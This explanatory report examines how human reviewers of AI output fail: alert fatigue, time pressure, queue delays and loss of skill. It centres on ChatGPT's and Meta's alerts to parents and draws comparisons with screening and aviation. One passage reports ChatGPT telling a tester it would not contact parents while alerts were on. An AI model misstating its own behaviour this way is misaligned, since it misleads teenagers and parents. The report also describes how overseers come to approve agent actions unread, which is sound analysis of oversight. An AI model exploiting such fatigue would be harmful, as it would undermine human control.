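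Another sign of alert fatigue is that people look for ways to stop the alerts. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A reviewer on a moderation team might similarly approve cases in bulk or set up a filter for a troublesome category.

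Managers can also track how often a reviewer overrules the software as the number of alerts rises. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this for AI agents, drawing on a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of how workload, complex work and repeated alerts affected alert fatigue in clinicians. A falling rate may reflect alert fatigue, but it could also mean that the software has improved.

Each parent receives alerts about only one or two children. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts each week, the parent of a teenager who is fine would get a false alert about once every two years, too rarely to create a habit of dismissing alerts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages instead, a false alert could arrive about once a week, and many parents would probably stop opening alerts within a month or two.

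Averages also don't show how unevenly false alarms are likely to fall across families. A teenager who writes horror stories or likes bleak song lyrics may set off the screen repeatedly, so their parents could receive 20 false alerts in a year while most families receive none. If that teenager later writes about a real plan, their parents will have more reason than other parents to ignore the alert.

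### Too little time per case

A reviewer with a quota has to decide quickly whether a case deserves a closer look. A reviewer who must close ten cases an hour has six minutes for each, enough to read about 15% of a log that takes 40 minutes to read in full. Reading the whole log would use up the time for about six other cases. The reviewer may therefore sample a few passages or rely on the software's summary, and may let anything doubtful pass.

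Patent offices provide some evidence that trained reviewers make more errors and lean towards approval when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were, on average, less likely to be valid.

Larger workloads are also associated with more errors in radiology. *Fatigue in radiology* summarises a study of 2.9 million examinations that found more major discrepancies when radiologists had more work. The study was retrospective, so busy days may also have differed in other ways, such as the severity of the cases.

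The evidence on AI output is mostly testimony. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang describe an industry panel at their university in New Zealand. They write that someone with a generative AI tool can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which a specialist then needs hours to check and correct. They estimate that the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". None of this was measured, but it is easy to believe that checking such a report takes longer than producing it.

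Reviewers under time pressure spend less time on each case, and hardly more time on long conversations than on short ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for both signs. Speed alone is weak evidence of poor review, because the English mammogram readers cut their time per case by a quarter without missing more cancers. But a reviewer who closes a 40-minute log in four minutes has certainly not read all of it.

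### Contract raters and school moderators

Contract raters often judge answers on subjects they don't know, and their main constraint is likely to be time. A rater with no medical training could look up each claim in an answer about drug interactions, but that might take half an hour. With a few minutes per answer, the rater can judge only whether it is clear, polite and complete. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study were also short of time when they approved many wrong answers.

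More time would help only if the rater could use it to find errors. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had access to the whole video on cell division and still accepted its error. For subjects like that, a rater needs a way to decline the task or pass it to someone qualified, and a pay system that penalises slow or declined tasks would discourage raters from doing either.

A moderator who checks messages that software has flagged on pupils' school accounts, by contrast, reads many short items. At 30 seconds per message, a moderator could check 900 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Suppose that 1% of these, or nine a day, concern a pupil in real danger. If the moderator missed 30% of them, as people did in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment when targets were equally rare, about three pupils a day would get no help from the review.

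The moderator would learn from the other 891 messages that dismissing a message is nearly always right. More time per message would probably achieve little here. A better screen would help more, because the moderator would see fewer harmless messages and harmful ones would be less rare. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular company's moderators.

### When output grows faster than review

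Naito turns the problem of workload into a general argument about AI. Let *V* be the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time that each item needs, and *C* the reviewer time available. People can examine everything properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

When reviewers have more items than they can check, they skip some or give each one less attention than it needs. If this continues, they end up signing off on items without examining them. The organisation may not notice, because it learns only of the errors its reviewers catch.

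The argument depends on growth. Naito assumes that AI lets the load grow by a percentage each year, like compound interest, while an organisation adds reviewers at a steady rate at best. The load then overtakes capacity sooner or later, however much spare capacity there was at first. In the simplest case, where capacity stays the same and the load grows at a yearly rate *g*, the number of years until this happens is

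ln(*C* ÷ initial load) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

Suppose the company in the staffing example employs four reviewers, who have 150 hours a week for 113 hours of alerts. If the load grows by 30% a year, it exceeds their capacity after about 13 months. Doubling the team to eight adds only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would give the original team less extra time, about 11 months, but would roughly double the time before the load exceeds any team's capacity.

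Some of the figures Naito cites show rapid growth in submissions. Researchers who adopted language models posted 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito argues that review becomes nominal under such growth, but these figures measure only submissions, and Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis.

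It is also meant for a limited set of cases, such as patents, court filings and academic peer review, where anyone can submit more work, nobody can check it mechanically, errors are serious and a person or organisation remains responsible. Chatbot conversations only partly fit this description. Users can write as much as they like, but the company decides how many conversations its software sends to reviewers. If the reviewers are overloaded, the company can raise the threshold for an alert. The workload then looks manageable, but some real cases never reach a reviewer.

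Naito's weakest assumption is that review capacity can't keep pace with the load. In his model, load overtakes capacity only if it grows faster, so a company whose income rises with use could avoid overload by hiring reviewers at the same rate, though it might not be willing to pay for them. His preferred remedy is to cap how much material enters review. That might work for patent applications, but a company can't reasonably ask a teenager in crisis to wait until next month.

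### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

Naito's argument would apply even if reviewers' ability never declined, but Mitchell and colleagues claim that reviewing itself makes people worse at it.

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over a task, the person gets less practice at it and follows the situation less closely. But the machine needs help mostly in unusual cases, which demand the most skill. A programmer who has spent two years only approving an AI agent's code may therefore struggle to find a subtle fault in it, even when alert and in no hurry.

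Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite reports from some developers who feel distant from code they have to review, and early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays.

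This evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it. People can take shortcuts without having lost a skill, and a brain measurement taken during essay writing doesn't show whether someone would miss an AI system's mistakes. A direct test would measure how many errors the same reviewers catch before and after months of supervising AI. The fall among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so it may have been temporary.

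Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must authorise while following a changing plan. They add that AI systems are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Both points suggest that supervising agents is harder than using a search engine, but they don't show that a person's ability declines.

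Mammogram readers have to stay in practice, and they examine the images themselves, making thousands of judgements a year. This suggests that the risk of losing skill is greater for someone who used to do the work and now mostly approves what a machine has done, such as a child psychiatrist who has stopped seeing patients and only checks a chatbot's risk ratings. Parents have no clinical skill to lose, but they might pay less attention to changes at home if they came to assume that an alert would arrive whenever something was wrong.

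Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed all of it. If tired users approve whatever is quick to skim and developers train on those approvals, the training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careful review even harder. The first step has some support, since Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands that came after 50 or more other requests.

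## Getting a warning to someone in time to act

A reviewer can judge a case correctly and still be too late. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot at half past ten in the evening that they want to die, and a parent reads an accurate alert about it the next morning. The time before anyone steps in is the sum of several delays:

time to intervention = detection + wait for review + judgement + delivery + the parent's reading and response

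The table follows this invented alert through each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Time taken | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flags the conversation after several messages | 10 minutes | 22:40 |
| Wait for review | The case sits in a reviewer's queue | 24 minutes | 23:04 |
| Judgement | The reviewer reads it and decides to alert the parent | 6 minutes | 23:10 |
| Delivery | A text message reaches the parent's phone | 1 minute | 23:11 |
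| Reading | The parent is asleep and sees the text in the morning | 7 hours 19 minutes | 06:30 |
| Response | The parent goes to the teenager's room | 5 minutes | 06:35 |

The company took 41 minutes, which would meet a one-hour target. Even instant review would hardly have helped this family, because nearly all the delay came after the text arrived. If the parent had been awake, the queue would have been the longest delay. When software looks for a pattern, detection can take longer than all the other steps combined, as with Leo, whose parents heard nothing for a month.

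### Waiting for a reviewer

A queue can become very long even when the reviewer has enough time for every case. In the simplest model of a queue,

mean time = 1 ÷ (review rate − arrival rate)

The mean time includes both the wait and the review. The table shows the formula's results for a reviewer who clears 10 cases an hour. The last column comes from the same model.

| Cases arriving per hour | Mean time | Share finished within an hour |
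|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 99% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 86% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 63% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 39% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 10% |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 an hour, the workload grows by 19% but the mean time quadruples. This happens because cases arrive unevenly and a reviewer can't work ahead during quiet periods. When several cases arrive together, a reviewer with little spare time takes hours to catch up.

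At 9 arrivals an hour, cases take one hour on average, but 37% take longer. To finish 95% of cases within an hour, this reviewer could accept only about 7 an hour and would be idle for 30% of the shift. If a manager fills that idle time to avoid waste, teenagers will wait longer.

The formula assumes that one reviewer reviews every case in order of arrival. Cases must arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate below the review rate. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The queue must also have had time to settle, which takes days at 9.5 arrivals an hour. If a reviewer started a single shift with an empty queue, the average delay would be shorter than two hours.

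Several of these assumptions don't hold in real queues. The 1,134 weekly alerts in the earlier example amount to 6.75 an hour, and with one reviewer always on duty, a case would take about 18 minutes on average. But if arrivals doubled for four hours one evening, the queue would grow by 3.5 cases an hour, and a case that arrived at the end of that period would take about an hour and a half.

Covering every hour of the week also takes at least five full-time people, rather than the three estimated from total reading time. Three people couldn't keep up with the reading anyway, because together they work 112.5 hours a week and the alerts take 113.4 hours to read.

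A company can shorten the wait without hiring anyone. If two reviewers share one queue of 19 cases an hour, they finish each case about an hour after it arrives on average, compared with two hours if each has a separate queue of 9.5 cases an hour. A single reviewer could also take urgent cases first. If one of the 9.5 cases each hour is urgent, it would be finished about 12 minutes after it arrives on average, and the others after about 2 hours 13 minutes. But the software has to identify the urgent case, and a real emergency that it ranks as routine would wait longer than it would without the ranking.

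### ChatGPT's alerts

OpenAI's alerts pass from software to a small trained team and then to a parent, who cannot read the conversation. According to *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from the summer of 2026, the software looks for signs of serious self-harm and for conversations about acts of violence. In cases of violence, the team decides whether to act against the account. The linked parent gets the alert by text message, email or push notification.

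When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026, OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said that full-time employees reviewed all flagged content before the company alerted a parent. She added that the company aimed to send alerts within an hour of the teenager's message, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

By late October OpenAI's promise of human review was narrower and did not cover every alert. OpenAI states in *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* that trained reviewers evaluate concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before it sends an alert. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced a third kind of alert, which tells parents that the company has deactivated a teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. For these alerts, OpenAI says only that review processes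 "may differ".

OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour but has not published how often it does. It has the same target for Trusted Contact, a similar system in which adults choose someone for the company to notify. Jonas told CNN that OpenAI had enough staff to review flagged content and reach parents within the hour. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, doubted it. He told Engadget he wanted to know how many chats the company flags and reviews each day, how many people do the work and how long they spend on each review. An outsider would need those figures to estimate the review queue.

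An alert can also fail after a reviewer approves it. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so a second parent gets no alert, even if only that parent is awake. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the safety alerts, although OpenAI notifies the parent that the accounts were unlinked.

When OpenAI introduced the alerts in 2025, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. To do that, it would need to know whether a parent had seen the alert, and sending a text or email does not confirm that.

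### Meta's alerts

In July 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, started similar alerts about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), software flags a conversation and a person then reviews it. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway. *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the alert leaves out the teenager's exact message but includes expert tips on how to raise the subject.

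| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Self-harm, disordered eating, account deactivation over violence | Suicide and self-harm |
| Human review before the alert | Yes for the first two subjects; "may differ" for the third | Yes, while Meta improves its detection |
| Time target | Within an hour of the message | None announced |
| Parent receives | Type of concern, support resources | Notification, expert advice |
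| Emergency services | OpenAI was working on a process in 2025 | Meta is building a way to alert them |

Meta's rule for unclear cases should make review faster, because a reviewer who can't tell whether the teenager was serious doesn't have to search the rest of the log. Parents will also get more false alarms. Meta says it reviews every flagged chat "as we continue to improve our detection", which leaves it free to stop once it trusts the software more.

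Meta has more experience contacting emergency services. It already alerts them to Facebook and Instagram posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the year before the announcement. The system it is building for Meta AI would cover adults as well as teenagers. The alerts to parents began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026.

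### What the test of ChatGPT for Teens found

Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, checked for alerts to parents in two ways. One was a dedicated test in which they opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before chatting. They played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Sessions lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

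The institute also ran its ordinary mental health tests for weeks on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts were serious enough that the chatbot should offer a crisis resource, such as a helpline.

| | New accounts | Longer testing before launch | Longer testing after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | More than a dozen | One | One |
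| Crisis-level prompts | Explicit disclosures in every session | 541 of 990 | 251 of 450 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | No alert | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level prompt | Within the hour |

The "handful" of alerts that the Los Angeles Times reported came from the longer testing, not from the new accounts.

Two alerts for 541 prompts can't be read as a hit rate of 0.4%, because the psychiatrists judged when the chatbot should offer a crisis resource, which is a lower threshold than alerting a parent, and OpenAI may intend one alert to cover a whole series of messages. Across both periods, the testers received 4 alerts for 792 crisis-level prompts, or about 0.5%, though both accounts eventually produced an alert. Whether alerts are counted by prompt or by account, three days is far too long for a parent to wait after a suicidal message.

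Alerts may be getting faster. Robbie Torney, head of AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget that when the group tested the system in November 2025, alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came. After the 2026 launch, both alerts arrived within an hour. Two alerts are too few to show that OpenAI usually meets its target.

Until a parent responds, the chatbot's own reply may be the only help the teenager gets. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a helpline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two periods, so the new teen settings may not have caused these differences.

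In one conversation on a linked account, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believed this could feel deceived when a parent mentioned an alert.

### The dispute over newly linked accounts

After the testing, OpenAI told the institute that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Its August help page did not mention a delay, but by late October the company was warning parents that it could take "up to a few hours". OpenAI told Marketplace that if linking was incomplete, the tests would not establish whether the alerts work as designed (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also suggested a technical issue may have delayed messages.

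The institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its findings. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* adds that, before testing, the institute had confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched. Alerts about eating disorders went live on 10 September, so that assurance can't have been right for them unless the tests began later. Post-launch testing began on 25 August, and two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders.

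The number of accounts past the three-hour mark matters a great deal. If OpenAI's system normally sends an alert in half of such conversations, and six accounts had been linked long enough for it to send one, the chance that no alert would be sent for any of them is less than 2% (0.5⁶). With only one such account, the chance is 50%. The institute says "some" and "others" without giving numbers.

The institute's explanation is that alerts depend on an account's history of troubling conversations rather than how serious any one disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time would be poorly protected. But the accounts that produced alerts also had older links and many more crisis-level prompts, and at least the one used after the launch was a paid account. The linking delay would produce much the same contrast between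 old and new accounts. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

OpenAI's objection is much weaker against the longer testing, which ran for about five weeks before the launch and five weeks after it. A new link between accounts might explain the alert that came three hours late, but it could not explain the one that came three days late. And if the three-hour rule fully explains why no alerts came for the new accounts, the rule is itself a weakness, since a worried parent might link accounts because the teenager seems to be in trouble that evening.

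The institute did not calculate how closely its expert raters agreed. This matters for the classification of 541 and 251 prompts as crisis-level, because psychiatrists can disagree widely, as they did in Jafari and colleagues' study. It doesn't affect the number of alerts, which depends only on whether emails arrived.

The institute's funders include philanthropists, technology companies and the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. The foundation's funding would be more likely to make the institute lenient than harsh. But Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law and campaigns for stricter rules, so a poor result supports its case.

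### Why the test can't show which stage failed

The testers could see only the message going in and whether an alert arrived. If no alert came, the software may have missed the conversation, a reviewer may have read it and decided against an alert, the case may still have been in the queue, or the alert may have failed to reach the parent.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. If parents hear about 10% of dangerous conversations, the software may be flagging only 10% and the reviewers forwarding all of those, or the software may be flagging all of them and the reviewers forwarding only 10%. Hiring more reviewers would barely help in the first case, and improving the software would barely help in the second.

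Delays are just as hard to interpret. If an alert arrives three days after the first disclosure, it may have sat in a queue all that time, or the software may have flagged nothing until a message on the third day triggered an alert within minutes.

The reviewers may have been right to dismiss some cases. An account that goes through 13 clinical conditions in a few weeks could easily look like a test, and a reviewer who noticed this might see no reason to alert anyone. This explanation fits the new accounts less well, because each played a single teenager with one kind of problem. But one of those teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her in more danger. A reviewer might have been justified in withholding that alert, though the teenager would still have needed help from someone else.

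OpenAI could settle much of this with its records of when the software flagged each conversation, when a reviewer opened it, what the reviewer decided and when the alert went out. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send them. OpenAI had still not released safety data for individual features when the institute published its results.

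### Phone calls within 15 minutes

Alongside and Sonar, two mental health apps for teenagers that schools provide to their pupils, handled simulated crises much faster. Both combine a chatbot with human staff. In the tests for Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), a trained person from each app was on the phone with the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. The institute told KJZZ (2026), an Arizona radio station, that staff also notified the school. In the most serious simulation, they began mandated reporting, in which the law requires them to tell the authorities that a child may be suffering abuse.

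A phone call can wake a parent, and the caller knows whether anyone answered. If nobody answers, the caller can try the school or another relative. The parent can ask when the conversation took place and what to do next. Education Week (2026) reports that the institute recommends quick phone contact as the standard for every product.

This would be hard to copy in ChatGPT. A school can supply a guardian's phone number and has staff who know the pupil, whereas ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users worldwide. The institute accepts that this justifies some difference in method.

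Calls also take time. In the earlier worked example, the less accurate reviewer passes on 308 alerts a week. At 20 minutes each, calls for these alerts would take about 103 hours, almost as long as reviewing all 1,134 cases. The more accurate reviewer raises fewer false alarms and passes on only 172 alerts, so calls would take about 57 hours. A company could also reserve calls for the most urgent alerts and send texts for the rest.

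Simulations in two school apps show that a chatbot company can have someone phone a guardian within minutes if it has the staff and the guardian's phone number. But they can't show how quickly staff would respond at three in the morning or when many pupils were in crisis at once.

### An alert without a time or context

The two alerts that arrived after the launch included the child's name and the type of concern, but not the time of the conversation. In one, the only indication of timing was that the child had "recently" discussed behaviours that may be associated with disordered eating. A parent reading such an alert can't tell whether the child wrote the message ten minutes ago or three days ago, as could have happened before the launch.

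OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help the teenager contact someone they trust, a professional or a crisis line. Parents who believe the teenager may harm themselves should call emergency services. A parent can do all of this without knowing when the message was written, and it is safest to assume it is recent. But the timing matters to a parent at work who has to decide whether to leave at once, and a parent whose child seemed upset on Tuesday but has been cheerful since can't tell which mood the message reflects.

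The lack of context also weakens the parent's main advantage, knowledge of the child. A parent may know that the teenager is writing a story about suicide for school, but can't tell whether the story set off the alert. OpenAI's support staff cannot provide the transcript, so the parent can only ask the teenager, who may give the same explanation whether or not they are in danger.

OpenAI sent only one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating, although the testers kept writing about both subjects. A parent who hears nothing more for a week might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the danger has passed.

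Delay and missing details in a warning probably matter less for an eating disorder than for a suicide plan. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for teenagers with eating disorders gives parents an active role in restoring the child's weight. Parents need to know about the disorder to take on that role, but finding out a few hours late would seldom affect the treatment.

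Parents want more context than these alerts give, but more detail can reduce the teenager's privacy. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it limits what it shares about eating disorders. Vidhya Ramalingam, whose organisation Moonshot advised OpenAI on its alerts about violence, wants parents to have "a route to more context". Common Sense Media recommends that alerts include the time and further details, and that OpenAI publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take. Adding the time would be the easiest of these changes and would reveal almost nothing about what the teenager wrote.

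## How expert review works in other safety-critical settings

England's breast screening programme checks about two million women a year, and its readers find cancer in fewer than one in a hundred. Mammogram readers, like moderators reviewing alerts, can miss a real danger or alarm someone needlessly. Each mammogram reader has a colleague who checks the same images, a minimum caseload, and a record of which women later turned out to have cancer, but few people who review AI output have all three.

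### Breast screening

*Breast screening* (2024), the official guidance for the English programme, requires two readers to examine every woman's mammograms. If both recommend more tests, the woman is normally recalled. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group arbitrates. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, to reduce false alarms. Arbitration can't find a cancer that both readers missed, because it only covers cases that at least one of them flagged.

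The programme's software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, but paperwork sometimes reveals it. Research cited in the guidance suggests that hiding it helps readers find more cancers but also leads to more false recalls.

Each reader must examine at least 5,000 cases a year. Once a year, readers compare their recall and cancer detection rates with those of their peers, which occasionally leads to retraining. Readers who recall too many women review their false alarms, while those with a normal recall rate review the cancers they missed. Readers also take external tests such as PERFORMS, a set of deliberately difficult practice cases.

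The 5,000-case minimum was originally based on expert opinion rather than research. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) later compared 759 readers in England who had together examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

| Cases read per year | Women recalled | Recalls that found cancer | Healthy women recalled per 1,000 |
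|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 51 |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 14.4% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 17.0% | 37 |
| 15,000 | 3.8% | 19.9% | 30 |

Readers found about 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women whatever their caseload, but busier readers raised fewer false alarms. Practice may have made the busier readers more accurate, or centres may have given more work to readers who were already accurate. The minimum caseload is also less strict than it sounds, since 42% of these readers did not meet it.

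A second reader found a modest number of additional cancers. First readers who read 2,000 cases a year missed about one cancer per 1,000 women that the second reader caught. Those who read 15,000 cases a year missed about half as many. By these numbers, the second reader raised the number of cancers detected by roughly 6% to 13%. The researchers caution that the pairing of readers and the arbitration system could have influenced this result, and they had no data on cancers that both readers missed.

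Many of the mammogram readers were not doctors. Radiographers with university training in this work found as many cancers as consultant radiologists and recalled no more women. The more senior consultant radiographers also found as many cancers but recalled somewhat more women. This suggests that moderators reviewing AI systems might learn to judge one well-defined risk without qualifying as psychiatrists, though the radiographers had formal training, plenty of practice and a clear standard to learn from.

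### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could take over part of the second reader's work. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

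The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026) reports the final results. The detection rates and workload figure in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

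| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Hit rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | – | 44% lower |

The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance, since the plausible range is from 35% fewer to 18% more, although the university claimed "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The trial was designed only to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, which it did.

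Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a statistically significant increase, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much as detections rose. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed for longer. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed.

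Even so, radiologists working with AI did at least as well as two radiologists working without it, and with much less reading. In Chen and colleagues' study of tutoring, by contrast, people who received AI advice were less accurate than the AI. The radiologists were specialists who looked at the images themselves, and the researchers had tested the whole arrangement, not just the software. We can't tell from the trial which of these differences mattered most.

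The saving in work could leave some readers with too few cases. An English reader with 8,000 cases a year who lost 44% of them would have about 4,500 left, which is below the programme's minimum. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, warns, as Mitchell and colleagues do, that people who oversee AI may lose their skill. It recommends regular work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The English figures partly support this concern, because readers with fewer cases recalled more healthy women but found no fewer cancers.

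Neither arrangement catches everything. Standard double reading in MASAI missed about a quarter of the cancers that were diagnosed within two years. In Germany, which also uses two readers, screening detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, so a miss was not necessarily a reader's mistake.

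### Baggage screening

Airport security officers look for weapons and explosives that most of them will never see in a real bag. To keep them alert and measure their performance, many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The software reveals that the threat was artificial if the officer flags the bag, and reports a miss if the officer lets it pass. The airport can then calculate each officer's hit rate, which would be impossible with real bombs because they are so rare.

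The inserted pictures also make threats more common, which may counteract people's reluctance to flag rare targets, an effect Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory. But an officer can learn to recognise pictures from a limited library, so a good score on them doesn't prove that the officer would spot an unfamiliar device.

European Union rules also limit time at the screen. When bags arrive continuously, officers should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes, then spend at least 10 minutes on other tasks or a break.

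Covert tests check the whole checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past security in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, an alarm sounded, but the officer who patted the tester down missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back.

The 96% failure rate doesn't give a hit rate for X-ray readers, because some testers carried the item on their bodies and all of them knew how checkpoints work. But it shows why an airport needs covert tests as well as inserted images, since officers could score well on the images while the checkpoint as a whole still failed. Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens resembled a covert test because it checked only whether an alert arrived.

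### Air traffic control

An air traffic controller needs a licence, a medical certificate and separate approval for the unit and type of position where they work, so a controller who is qualified at one airport can't simply start work at another. In Britain, controllers must take a 30-minute break after at most two hours of work.

Air traffic controllers' work can be judged against an unusually clear standard. En route, they typically keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and radar data show when two aircraft have come closer. This loss of separation counts as an error even if the aircraft were in no danger of colliding. Investigators can therefore learn from errors long before a crash, whereas a chatbot company may hear of a missed case only when a family sues. Counting these incidents doesn't give a hit rate, though, because controllers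 mostly prevent conflicts rather than pick dangerous cases out of a batch.

Air traffic managers can also limit the work that reaches a controller. Each block of airspace has a capacity, and managers hold flights on the ground when more aircraft are due to enter than its controllers can handle. This works because an aircraft that has not taken off can usually wait. Naito proposes the same approach for AI output, treating the reviewer's attention as a fixed limit and delaying output that exceeds it.

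Qualified people can still fail when these protections lapse. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The controller in Zurich was working two positions alone while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the collision warning system. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision. A company takes a similar risk if it leaves a well-trained night reviewer alone with two queues.

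### When the watcher has little or no training

Parents who use home breathing monitors have a job much like that of parents who receive chatbot alerts. A sensor tracks a baby's breathing or heart rate, and an alarm sounds if either crosses a threshold. The Collaborative Home Infant Monitoring Evaluation, an American study published in 2001, followed 1,079 infants and recorded at least one event beyond the usual alarm thresholds in 41% of them, but an extreme event in only 10%. Loose sensors can also set off alarms. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to rely on home monitors to prevent sudden infant death.

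A parent who hears this alarm can go to the cot and see whether the baby is breathing. If the alarm is false, the parent loses some sleep and gets a fright, but usually finds out within seconds that nothing is wrong. Parents can't check a chatbot alert this way, because a teenager who is sitting calmly at dinner may still be in danger.

Training also changes what a watcher notices. People who are drowning are often quiet and unable to wave or shout for help, so a bystander who expects a struggle may see nothing wrong. In screen-based tests by the psychologists Victoria Laxton and David Crundall, lifeguards detected simulated drownings better than people without lifeguard experience. Parents who wait for a teenager to mention suicide outright could similarly miss the danger, because withdrawal or giving away belongings may be the only sign.

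But training doesn't ensure that a person keeps watching. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over when the software failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the driver had been looking at her phone and looked up too late. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to identify her correctly or predict her path.

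The board also blamed Uber. The company had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the camera footage that could have shown them when a driver had stopped watching.

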